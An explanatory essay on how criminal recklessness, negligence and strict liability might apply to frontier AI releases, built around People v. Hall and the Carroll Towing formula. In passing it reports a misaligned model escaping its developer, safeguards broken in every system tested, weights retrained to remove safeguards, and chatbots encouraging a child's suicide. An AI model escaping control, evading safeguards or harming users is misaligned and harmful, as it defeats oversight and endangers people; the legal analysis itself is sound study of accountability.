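# What counts as a substantial and unjustifiable risk when releasing a frontier AI model

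## What a release decision is, and the legal words used to judge it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability when it is made. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each company largely decides for itself when a new model is safe enough to release, meaning to make it available to anyone outside the company. The companies mostly base this decision on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, written down in advance, that require extra safeguards or stop the release. American criminal law has an older and more general test for people who endanger others. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" is reckless. How prosecutors and courts will apply criminal law to AI developers remains uncertain, according to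 Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers.

What counts as a "frontier" model changes over time. Legislators have tried to define the term by the amount of computation used to train a model, often with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year fell below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic now recommends a threshold ten times lower. A computation threshold is easy to write into a statute, but it is a poor guide to which release decisions are dangerous.

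### Forms of release

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine which output it produces from a given input. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that forms of release differ in who can access the weights.

The most common form of release at the frontier is a public service. The company keeps the weights, and users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. This control lets the company watch for suspicious requests, demand proof of age or profession, retrain the model to fix flaws, or cut off a user. These safeguards can fail. The UK AI Security Institute, in a 2025 report that Ramakrishnan quotes, found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although the best-guarded models took longer to break and required more sophisticated attacks.

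A company can also restrict access to chosen users. It might give operators of critical infrastructure a model with strong hacking abilities before releasing it to the public, so they can find and patch their weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. OpenAI staged a release as early as 2019, when it put out the smallest version of a language model first and held back the larger ones over fears of misuse.

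Once a company publishes a model's weights for download, anyone can copy them, and anyone with modest technical skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A company can shut down a service or close an account, but it cannot monitor, correct or recall copies on other people's machines, so only this form of release is irreversible. The decision also rests on incomplete knowledge, because a little further training or some added software can sharply raise a model's performance, and the best ways of drawing out an ability may be discovered only after release. Ramakrishnan does not think these problems rule out downloadable weights. They let outside researchers inspect a model's inner workings, which some safety research requires, and they may dilute the power of a few large firms.

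The form of release would also affect how a court looks at the decision. A company that runs a model as a service keeps deciding to run it, so what it learns from incidents bears on its later decisions. Publishing weights is a single decision, so the natural question is what the company knew when it published them.

Internal deployment, a company's use of its own model inside the firm, is not a release. Developers use their most powerful models to speed up and automate their own research, and to test and monitor other models. This can still lead to harm outside the company. Ramakrishnan cites a first known case of a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) escaping from a frontier company and causing mischief outside it. Thieves or hostile states may also steal weights that a company never meant to share. Product-liability law mostly concerns things a company sells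 or distributes, but the general duty to take reasonable care also covers internal use.

### Recklessness and the other levels of fault

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, adopted the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a text for legislatures to draw on. Under section 2.02(2)(c), a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that an element of the offence, such as a death, is present or will result from his conduct. The risk must be such that, given the purpose of his conduct and the facts he knew, disregarding it is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation.

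Recklessness requires actual awareness of the risk, so someone who never thought of the danger is not reckless, however obvious it was. An AI company acts responsibly when it tests for dangerous abilities, but if it finds one, it gains the knowledge that could make a later release reckless. Ramakrishnan has a similar worry about civil law, where the prospect of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Deliberate ignorance protects a defendant only partly, because prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing that the defendant avoided learning the facts.

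The Code gives no numerical threshold for "substantial". It refers to the risk's "nature and degree", which seems to cover the severity of the harm as well as its probability, so a small chance of many deaths may count as substantial where the same chance of a broken window would not. In a case about a fatal ski collision, a Colorado court accepted that a risk of death can be substantial even when death is unlikely. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the definition, says it is impossible to state precisely which risks a defendant may not ignore under criminal law.

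A risk can be large and still be justified. A surgeon who knows that one in three patients dies during an operation is not reckless to perform it on someone who will otherwise die within the week. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes an unjustifiable risk as one that has no valid reason behind it, judged by what a reasonable person would do. That definition is of little use with companies, which always have some reason to release a product. The Code mentions the purpose of the conduct, which suggests weighing the risk against the reasons for taking it. A criminal case would consider the benefits of a release as part of that weighing. The text leaves unclear whether "substantial" and "unjustifiable" are separate requirements or whether they trade off, so that a weak enough reason makes even a slight risk too much.

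The requirement of a gross deviation excludes ordinary lapses. The deviation is measured against what a law-abiding person would do "in the actor's situation", and this comparison is open to dispute for a frontier developer because so few firms are in that situation. If all of them released models after little testing, a defendant would say that its conduct was normal, and a prosecutor would answer that a habit shared by five competitors does not set the standard for lawful behaviour.

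Recklessness is the third of the Code's four levels of fault. Civil negligence, in the last row below, comes from tort law, under which injured people sue for damages.

| Level of fault | State of mind about the harm | Shortfall in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm is the person's conscious object | No separate test |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain | No separate test |
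| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it | Gross deviation from a law-abiding person's conduct |
| Criminal negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | Gross deviation from a reasonable person's care |
| Civil negligence | No awareness needed | Failure to take reasonable care, gross or not |

Few people think a company releases a model in order to hurt people, or while nearly certain that it will, so the argument over releases is mostly about the bottom three rows of the table. Recklessness and criminal negligence differ only in whether the person saw the risk, a distinction that is harder to apply than it looks. *The Language of Mens Rea*, an article on how jurors handle these categories, cites experiments in which subjects had great difficulty sorting some of the mental states, especially recklessness.

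The bar for civil negligence is lower. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a developer already owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage. Courts generally treat a failure to follow the industry's own safety standards as strong evidence of a breach. Strict liability does not require fault. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026), a proposal for state legislatures, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm from their models "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent".

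The Code itself is not law either. In his foreword to the American Law Institute's official edition, *Model Penal Code* (1985), Herbert Wechsler, then the institute's director, counted thirty-four state codes that it had influenced in some part. His list includes Colorado, Florida and Indiana, but not California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, where a draft code failed to pass. Robinson and Dubber (2007), in *The American Model Penal Code*, still found "enormous diversity" among fifty-two American penal codes. Small changes of wording can matter. The Code refers to a "law-abiding person", while the model jury instruction in New Jersey Courts' *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* refers to a "reasonable person", which sounds closer to the language of negligence.

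California's courts have developed similar ideas. In *People v. Knoller*, as Just Security recounts, a woman walked two large dogs unmuzzled through her apartment building after repeated warnings and about thirty threatening incidents, and the dogs killed a neighbour. The state's supreme court held that implied malice, the mental state for one form of murder, requires awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life. The many warnings made it possible to prove that she had this awareness.

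### What a charge needs besides recklessness

Recklessness is a mental state, so a prosecutor cannot charge it on its own. A crime ordinarily also requires a wrongful act, and a statute must define the offence. The Code's homicide article, reprinted in H2O's *Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, treats a reckless killing as manslaughter, or as murder if it shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life". A negligent killing is the lesser crime of negligent homicide. If the definition of an offence doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. The Code's definition of "person" includes corporations where relevant, so a company can in principle be a defendant.

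Some offences require no injury. Section 211.2 makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly endanger another person, which covers conduct that "places or may place" someone in danger of death or serious injury. Section 220.2 makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly create a risk of catastrophe through fire, explosives or other dangerous means. Those means include floods, poison gas and anything else that could cause widespread injury or damage. That last phrase might cover an AI model, but a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that it does.

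For manslaughter and other crimes defined by a result, the prosecution must also prove causation. Under section 2.03, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. If the crime requires recklessness, the harm must also fall within the risk the defendant was aware of, or be of the same kind and not too remote or accidental. For example, if a company released a model knowing that it could help thieves break into bank accounts, and a user then used the model's advice to poison someone, the company's knowledge of the theft risk would not make it guilty of manslaughter.

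Liability is also harder to judge when other people's choices contribute to the harm. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. Recklessness is generally not enough to convict a developer of aiding a user's crime, because the prosecution must show that the developer meant to further it.

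### Burdens of proof, and judgment before and after harm

In a criminal trial the state must prove every element of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt, including that the defendant was aware of the risk. A civil plaintiff usually needs to show only that her case is more likely true than not. A company can therefore be acquitted and still owe large damages on the same evidence. Under the instruction from New Jersey Courts, jurors have to infer a defendant's state of mind because nobody can see it. In a case about a model release, they would presumably infer it from test results, internal warnings and staff messages.

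All of that happens after someone has brought a case, normally because of an injury. Van der Merwe and his co-authors distinguish rules that bind a company beforehand from penalties for breaking them and from damages once harm has occurred. The strongest rule that binds a company beforehand is a licence it must have to release its model. The United States has no federal licence for frontier models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review before release, which gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. In August the White House finalised a framework, also voluntary, for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models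 remains hidden* (2026) found that the text was still not public in September.

A court can also act before harm occurs by granting an injunction, an order to stop. A state might seek one on the ground of public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Such a suit seems unlikely to succeed against a new kind of model, which has no record of causing deaths. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a post whose author says they are not a lawyer, argues that American courts are more willing to stop people from repeating conduct that has already killed than to speculate about what might kill.

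Courts that judge a release after it causes harm have a record of what happened. But a company can't pay more in damages than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter the largest catastrophes. Jurors also know that the harm happened and may find it hard to believe that it ever looked unlikely, although under the Code's definition they must consider the circumstances that the defendant knew at the time. A regulator who acts before any harm occurs must work from forecasts.

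The cases that follow come from criminal courts, civil courts, statutes and company policies, and few use the Code's exact words. In every case, the questions are how likely and how serious the harm was, what the person or company making the decision knew at the time, and what justification they gave for taking the risk.

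## A fatal ski collision: when an unlikely death is a substantial and unjustifiable risk

On 20 April 1997, Nathan Hall, a lift operator at Vail in Colorado, was skiing down the mountain after his shift when he flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. He hit Allen Cobb, who was skiing across the slope, and killed him. Prosecutors charged Hall with manslaughter, which in Colorado means recklessly causing a death. In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court sent him to trial, although it thought the risk that he would kill someone was "probably slight". Fears about frontier models often concern harms that are also unlikely but very grave.

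### The evidence and the two dismissals

Buck Allen, a local judge and expert skier, testified that Hall passed him at about three times Allen's speed. He said Hall was heading straight down the slope with his weight back, his ski tips in the air and his arms out for balance, and that the bumps were controlling Hall's movements. Hall was not drunk. The coroner found that the blow had broken Cobb's skull where the bone is thickest, an injury he mostly saw in people thrown from cars. A detective with eleven years in the county knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers on the mountain.

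The county court dismissed the manslaughter charge. It looked at earlier Colorado cases, in which defendants had fired guns at people or kicked an unconscious man in the head, and decided that skiing "too fast for the conditions" was not as dangerous. The district court agreed, holding that a risk of death is substantial only if death is "at least more likely than not". The Christian Science Monitor's *Is careening down the slope a crime?* reported that Judge David Lass accepted that death was possible but did not find "a substantial risk of death in the event of collision". He drew his rule from two earlier opinions in which the state's supreme court had used the words "probability" and "likelihood" to describe recklessness. He took both words to mean better than even odds.

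### How the supreme court read each part of the definition

The supreme court held that he had misread those opinions. Justice Bender wrote for the court that a risk can be substantial even when the chance of harm is "well below fifty percent", because judges and jurors must weigh the likelihood of the harm together with its gravity. Someone who loads one bullet into a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger takes a substantial risk of killing them, though the chance of death is at most one in six. A high chance of a very minor harm is probably not a substantial risk. The court set no minimum probability for a risk of death.

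The court also objected that the lower courts had described Hall's conduct too generally. Driving a truck is not very dangerous, but driving one with failing brakes on a highway is. Installing a heater is safe enough, but a Connecticut court had found a substantial risk of death where an installer wired a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit. The court therefore considered the risk of skiing at Hall's speed, with as little control as he had, on a slope with people on it, rather than how often fast skiing kills people. A juror could conclude that skiing this way created a substantial risk of death, even though such deaths were rare on the mountain.

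The court judged whether the risk was unjustifiable by comparing it with the nature and purpose of the conduct. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 75% chance of killing the patient if the patient will certainly die without it. Hall served "no direct interest other than his own enjoyment", and a juror could find that his enjoyment did not justify the danger.

Colorado's statutory definition of recklessness does not mention a gross deviation, but the court required one because the legislature had modelled its code on the Model Penal Code and New York's. The court compared Hall with a reasonable, law-abiding person who was also a trained ski racer and a resort employee. A state law gives the uphill skier the main duty to avoid collisions. Breaking that law is not itself a crime, but the court thought an extreme breach could be evidence of a gross deviation. Hall had also skied this way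 for a considerable distance, which made it hard to call his conduct a momentary lapse.

The remaining question was whether Hall was aware of the risk. His high-school coach had taught him to ski safely and under control, he had raced, and he worked at a resort. The court held that a juror could infer from this that he knew he might hit and kill someone. A juror may also consider what someone with the same training would have understood. But if Hall never actually saw the danger, he was not reckless. Jurors may find it hard to separate what Hall knew from what such a person would have known, because the same evidence bears on both.

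None of this established Hall's guilt, because at this stage the prosecution needed only enough evidence for a reasonable person to entertain the belief that he was reckless, and the court had to read that evidence in the prosecution's favour.

### The verdict

The jurors, all skiers or snowboarders, deliberated for 18 hours in November 2000. According to CBS News' *Skier Found Guilty In Man's Death*, they convicted Hall of criminally negligent homicide instead of reckless manslaughter. Since the two offences differ only in whether the defendant was aware of the risk, the jurors probably agreed that Hall took a substantial and unjustifiable risk of killing someone, but were not sure he was aware of it.

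Hall did not testify, but the jurors heard a recording made in the emergency room without his knowledge. In it he admitted he had been out of control. He also called himself an expert who had always been able to stay in control, and said "It was just this one time". Expertise can support either side, because it shows that a person understood the danger in general but also explains why he might have thought himself safe.

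Judge Lass, who had earlier thrown the case out, sentenced Hall to 90 days in jail out of a possible six years, citing Hall's age and clean record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Skier Gets 90-Day Sentence for Death*. Hall appealed, arguing that the jury should have had the option of convicting him of reckless endangerment, a lesser charge. The appeals court ruled that he was not entitled to that option because he had admitted that his conduct caused a death, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*.

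### Two hurdles or one sliding scale

The ruling rejected the 50% rule but left the phrase "substantial and unjustifiable" ambiguous. Simons (2003), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, describes two ways to read it. The two words may be separate requirements, with "substantial" setting a fixed minimum probability, say 5%, regardless of the harm or the reason for risking it. Or they may form a sliding scale, on which a tiny risk of death is enough if the defendant had no decent reason to take it.

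The table shows how both readings apply to four cases, assuming that each person knows the odds and that taking an unjustified risk of this kind would be a gross deviation.

| Conduct | Chance of death | Fixed 5% minimum | Sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operates on a patient who will otherwise die | 30% | Substantial but justified | Justified |
| Someone fires a six-chamber revolver with one bullet at a friend, as a game | 17% | Reckless | Reckless |
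| Someone endangers a stranger for fun | 0.1% | Not reckless | Probably reckless |
| A driver endangers a stranger while rushing a dying passenger to hospital | 0.1% | Not reckless | Probably justified |

The surgeon imposes 300 times as much risk as the person who endangers a stranger for fun, but the surgeon's choice is more defensible on any view. The operation cuts the patient's chance of dying from 100% to 30%, which saves 0.7 of a life on average. Endangering the stranger causes a thousandth of a death on average and saves nobody. If a thousand people each did this, about one stranger would die, yet under the fixed minimum none of them would have been reckless, not even the person who caused the death. This seems a serious defect in the fixed minimum.

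The Code's official commentary gives some support to both views. It discusses awareness that a risk is substantial but never clearly requires awareness that it is unjustifiable, and Simons takes this as a sign that the two words set separate requirements. But a footnote allows that "less substantial risks might suffice" where there is no pretence of a justification. The Colorado court formally kept two requirements but came close to the sliding scale in substance, because it let the necessary probability fall as the harm grew worse and then accepted a slight risk taken for enjoyment as sufficient.

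A sliding scale may condemn too much. For example, a careful driver who goes out for a mildly pleasant drive imposes a very small risk of death on other people for very little benefit. Simons discusses this example in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, a review of a book by the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, who would reduce all of criminal law to weighing perceived risks against reasons. He agrees with them that the Code's "substantial" threshold should be dropped, or at least relaxed when the reason for a risk is especially bad. But he argues that the driver shouldn't be condemned, because other road users consent to such small risks, or would if asked, since they want to drive too. That argument is weaker for an AI release that endangers people who don't use the model and have never heard of it.

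Simons thinks the better reading of the commentary is that a defendant must know the risk is substantial but need not know it is unjustifiable. A company could not escape liability by sincerely believing that its product was worth the danger. Requiring knowledge that the risk is substantial can, however, help a defendant who realises there is some risk but foolishly concludes that it is tiny. Courts have split on such defendants. In New York, a man who believed he could stop a person's heartbeat and stab him harmlessly put three knives and a hatchet into his victim's chest. The state's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of negligent homicide. A Texas court upheld a reckless manslaughter verdict over a quick-draw game with a loaded gun, apparently without regard to whether the defendant thought the danger was minimal. Simons suggests deleting "substantial" from the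 definition, so that awareness of any risk would be enough and the jury would judge whether taking it was unjustifiable.

### What probability means for a harm that has never happened

Unlike the cases in the table, Hall's had no stated probability, and it is not obvious what the correct one would have been. Johnson (2011), in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, illustrates the problem with a Pennsylvania case. A man named Malone put one bullet in a five-chamber revolver, aimed it at his friend and pulled the trigger three times, killing him on the third pull. The court put the chance that three pulls would kill the friend at 60% or more. But the bullet was in the third chamber all along, so anyone who knew all the facts would have put the chance at zero for each of the first two pulls and 100% for the third.

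Some theorists, including Alexander, conclude that objective risk is an illusion and that the law should use the defendant's own estimate of the risk. One objection is that this lets a reckless optimist set his own standard. Asking what a reasonable person would have estimated does not help much either, because someone must first decide what that person knows.

Johnson bases a solution on the Code's phrase "the circumstances known to him". On this reading, the jury takes the facts the defendant actually knew and works out the probability itself. Malone knew that one of the five chambers held a bullet, but not which one, so the probability of firing it was one in five on the first pull, one in four on the second and one in three on the third. Any feeling he had about his luck is irrelevant. Judges already reason this way about police searches when they decide for themselves whether the facts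 the officer knew amounted to probable cause.

The word "known" also matters, because a false belief is not knowledge. Suppose a faulty test convinces a company that its model can design a lethal virus when it can't, and the company releases the model anyway. On Johnson's account, the false belief adds nothing to the risk. Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, reads the same text as counting such beliefs. He gives the example of a driver who speeds past a school believing that children are playing outside, when they are all indoors. Robinson thinks the Code makes this driver guilty of reckless endangerment, and he considers that a flaw in the Code.

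The important step in Johnson's argument for a harm without precedent is his definition of probability. He takes it to mean how strongly the available evidence points to an outcome, rather than how often the outcome would occur if someone repeated the same situation many times. In 1883 a Massachusetts doctor named Pierce killed a patient by keeping her for three days in flannels soaked in kerosene, and Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in that state, wrote the opinion upholding his conviction for manslaughter. Thirty years earlier, when kerosene was a new product, it would have been just as poisonous, but no one would have had much reason to expect a death. On Johnson's view, the legally relevant probability would therefore have been lower.

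So a harm can have a probability before it has ever happened, as long as there is evidence about it. Oddly, this means the law could treat two companies that release identical models as taking different risks, because only one had run the tests that revealed a dangerous ability.

The approach is weakest for new technologies, where it is most needed. Holmes measured danger by what "common experience" shows, and jurors have such experience with revolvers but not with engineered epidemics. Given the same test results, one expert might put the chance of disaster at 1% and another at one in a million, and no track record would show who was right. But in a 1907 negligence case that Johnson cites, Holmes referred to danger shown by common experience "or the special knowledge of the actor". A frontier developer's own scientists may have that kind of knowledge when the public does not.

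### Which risks the law forbids

Even if jurors agreed on a number for the risk, they would have no threshold to compare it with. Robinson objects that the Code contains no rule identifying the risks that people must not take. Jurors can use its definitions of recklessness and negligence to judge a particular person afterwards, but nobody can use them to learn beforehand what to avoid, which he regards as a separate function of a criminal code. Verdicts don't provide such a rule either. If the jury had acquitted Hall, other skiers could not have known whether such skiing was lawful or whether Hall had merely been less blameworthy than he looked. From his conviction, they could learn that he went too far, but not what speed would have been lawful.

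Robinson proposes that the law first define a "prohibited risk" and only then ask whether the defendant was culpable. A risk would be prohibited if the harm were so likely and so serious that a reasonable person would not think the circumstances justified it. Benefits would count, so the danger of using dynamite may be acceptable for building a hospital but not for entertaining an explosives club. He concedes that a code can do little more than name the relevant factors, so a company reading his definition would still not learn whether one chance in ten thousand is too many. His case for a definition is strongest after a disaster, because some deaths result from risks low enough to be lawful, and without a definition, jurors who know the outcome have little to stop them from overestimating the risk.

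### A release with a small chance of mass death

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it gives real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The company adds safeguards, and its staff estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that a user will bypass these and start an epidemic that kills a million people. The company then releases the model. The expected number of deaths is 100, though by far the most likely number is zero.

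The company's lawyers could not rely on the low probability alone, at least in Colorado. The court's reasoning about the gravity of the harm applies easily to this case, though a fixed 5% minimum probability would end the prosecution. The lawyers also could not describe the conduct as "releasing a chatbot", which companies do all the time without killing anyone. By analogy with the truck and the heater, the conduct is releasing this model, with these test results and these safeguards. Awareness of the risk would be easier to prove than it was for Hall, because prosecutors would have a written estimate rather than evidence of a teenager's ski lessons. If the company's leaders had sincerely rejected the estimate and thought the true chance was one in a billion, they would be like the overconfident defendants on whom courts have split.

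Other steps have no precedent in the Hall opinion or the cases it cites. None of those courts multiplied a very small probability by a very large number of victims. The revolver example has one potential victim and odds of one in six, and a court might well refuse to extend that reasoning to odds of one in 10,000, however many people could die. Hall also struck Cobb himself, whereas the epidemic would happen only if a criminal chose to start it. And Hall could cite only fun as a benefit to weigh against the risk, while the company could point to medical research, useful work and perhaps defences against the same pathogens. The surgeon example is a poor model for weighing these, since the patient both runs the risk and gets the benefit.

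The comparison with a law-abiding person would also be uncertain. In Hall's case, the court could use a statute that required uphill skiers to avoid the people below them. In an AI case, a prosecutor would look for a similar rule in an AI law or in the company's own safety framework.

### Endangerment without a past disaster

If the epidemic never comes, nobody has died, so there can be no manslaughter charge. That leaves endangerment, which is only a misdemeanour under the Code even if the catastrophe would have killed a million people. Recklessly causing the catastrophe would be a felony.

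The main objection to such a charge is that American courts want the conduct to resemble something that has killed people before. Firing a gun into the air, fleeing from the police with an unwilling passenger in the car and building a bridge from poor materials all look like reckless endangerment, and each has killed people. No one has died in an epidemic that a released model helped to start, so on this view a judge who allowed the charge would be letting someone be punished for a harm that has only been predicted.

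The reply is that resemblance depends on how one describes the conduct. If a car chase counts, so presumably does a van chase, and probably a boat chase. A prosecutor could describe the release as careless work on a safety-critical system, a kind of carelessness that has killed many people, or compare the model to a dangerous animal whose owner failed to control it. Hall's case gives this reply some support, because jury convictions of skiers for homicide were unknown in Colorado and the court reasoned by analogy to trucks and heaters.

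But the Colorado court also had evidence that skiers do kill each other. It cited the two earlier deaths on the mountain to show that the risk existed, although the same figure showed how rare such deaths were. Describing the conduct more broadly cannot provide such evidence for an AI epidemic. The prosecutor would have to use the company's test results and expert testimony to persuade jurors beyond a reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial. The jurors would have to be sure only that the chance of an epidemic was real and too large to take, not that one was coming.

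## The Carroll Towing formula: how much the benefits of a release can count

Whether a risk is too large to take depends partly on how it compares with the burden of avoiding it. The best-known American statement of that comparison is in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit civil case about a sunken barge. The case concerns negligence, but it matters for recklessness too, because a prosecutor would struggle to show that a risk was unjustifiable if taking it was not even negligent. It also leads to what may be an AI company's best argument, that a model's benefits can make releasing it reasonable despite a known danger.

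### A barge with nobody on board

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside it. Two men from a tug checked its mooring lines before moving another boat, but they did not secure it properly. All six barges broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but the bargee, its caretaker, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak. The barge tipped over, lost its cargo and sank.

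The tug's owner and charterer argued that the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving the barge unattended. Judge Learned Hand reviewed a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule. He thought none was possible because an owner's duty varies with three things: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

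Hand put no numbers into the formula. He used it to explain why an owner's liability for leaving a barge unattended depends on the circumstances. A storm or a crowded harbour makes an accident more likely, but a bargee has to go ashore sometimes, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". Hand held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had a bargee on board during the working hours of daylight unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. This bargee's only excuse was a made-up story, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

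Hand left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and thought that local custom might settle it. But following custom is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) raises a possible exception. Courts judge doctors by their profession's customs because experts disagree about good practice, and Choi thinks the same standard may suit AI developers while their methods are changing so fast.

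### A safeguard that costs $50 million

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 0.2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $50 million would cut that chance to 0.1%. The relevant probability is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, so the safeguard prevents $100 million of expected harm. The $50 million burden is half of that, so a company that leaves the safeguard out is negligent.

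The developer is not necessarily reckless. Even if its staff had done this calculation and its leaders had read it, skipping a $50 million safeguard that would have reduced expected harm to others by $100 million may not be a gross deviation. If the safeguard cost $50,000, the reduction in expected harm would be 2,000 times its cost, and skipping it would look much worse.

Suppose the safeguard takes a month to build. People who would have used the model during that month lose its help with their work and their medical questions. Say this help is worth $80 million to them beyond what they would have paid, leaving aside the company's own lost sales. The burden then rises to $130 million, more than the safeguard saves, so the company may release the model without it. But if those people could get most of that help from older models, the delay might cost them only $20 million. The burden would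 then be $70 million, and the company would have to build the safeguard.

| What the burden includes | Burden | Expected saving | Must the company add the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of the safeguard | $50 million | $100 million | Yes |
| That cost and all the help users would have had from the model | $130 million | $100 million | No |
| That cost and only the help they could not get elsewhere | $70 million | $100 million | Yes |

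Apart from the $50 million, every figure here would be a guess in a real case. If the safeguard cut the risk to 0.15% instead of 0.1%, it would save only $50 million and be barely worth its price, even with no public benefits to weigh against it. It is hard to imagine a test that could distinguish those two probabilities for a harm that has never happened. A court would more likely use the formula as Hand did, to organise the argument about what the company should have done.

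Even with the safeguard, the model has a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster. If the disaster happens, a company that took every precaution the formula requires owes its victims nothing under negligence law but $100 billion under strict liability.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is a better rule than strict liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models that frontier systems run on. His main reason is that a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care can count externalized benefits, which go to people outside the company. Strict liability makes a company bear all the costs of its activity even if it captures only part of the benefits.

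In the example, a strictly liable company compares the $50 million safeguard with the $100 million it expects to save in damages, so it builds the safeguard. It has no financial reason to consider the $80 million that the delay costs its users. If that figure is right, building the safeguard leaves society $30 million worse off overall. A court applying negligence could count the $80 million and find the earlier release reasonable.

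Most of Ramakrishnan's examples concern what a model is willing to do, rather than when a company releases it. One model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Another sends email so efficiently that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases, and he thinks virtually every court would reject that result. Medical advice is a harder case. A chatbot might suggest a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient might die. If the developer had to pay for every such death, it would train its model to say less, and patients whom the model would have diagnosed correctly would lose its help.

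Foundation models make this problem worse because people use them for so many things. Unlike the maker of a narrow system, such as one that reads X-rays, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot anticipate most of the ways its system might go wrong, so it would also have difficulty insuring itself.

If a model does something egregious, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer from that behaviour alone that the developer was careless. He admits that negligence liability can discourage useful products, because courts make mistakes and lawsuits are expensive even for defendants who win. But judges can limit this effect, for example by ruling that a developer owes no duty of care in a whole category of cases if liability there would place too great a burden on the community.

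### The case for making developers pay regardless

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Weil (2024) responds to a Lawfare article by Ramakrishnan, van der Merwe and Anderljung. He accepts that AI development may benefit people who do not pay for it, but denies that this justifies letting developers impose risks on strangers for free. If society wants more of those benefits, it can pay for them directly with grants, tax credits or prizes. Exempting developers from the cost of their accidents is a poorly targeted subsidy because it rewards dangerous and useful work alike.

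Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decisions that matter. If the company receives an $80 million grant either way, it still compares $50 million with $100 million and delays the release. Only a payment for releasing the model a month earlier would change its decision. For medical advice or computer code, the government would have to set a separate reward for each kind of answer it wanted models to give. He seems right about the incentives, but his reply weakens his position, because if an expert agency cannot put a value on these benefits, a jury will find it difficult too.

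The two also disagree about whether courts would weigh the benefits of a release at all. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to take the same narrow approach to AI, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a model at all. In a manuscript of July 2026, which Ramakrishnan discusses, he adds that negligence does not cover behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because no reasonable precaution would have stopped it.

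Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model can itself be careless if a serious risk remains after safeguards. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision, which held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also searched the lawsuits over misaligned chatbots and found that the developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions, and none defended itself by calling the behaviour unpredictable.

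If Weil is right about the courts, part of Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence fails, because a court that never asks whether a release was worth its risk will not count the release's benefits in the company's favor.

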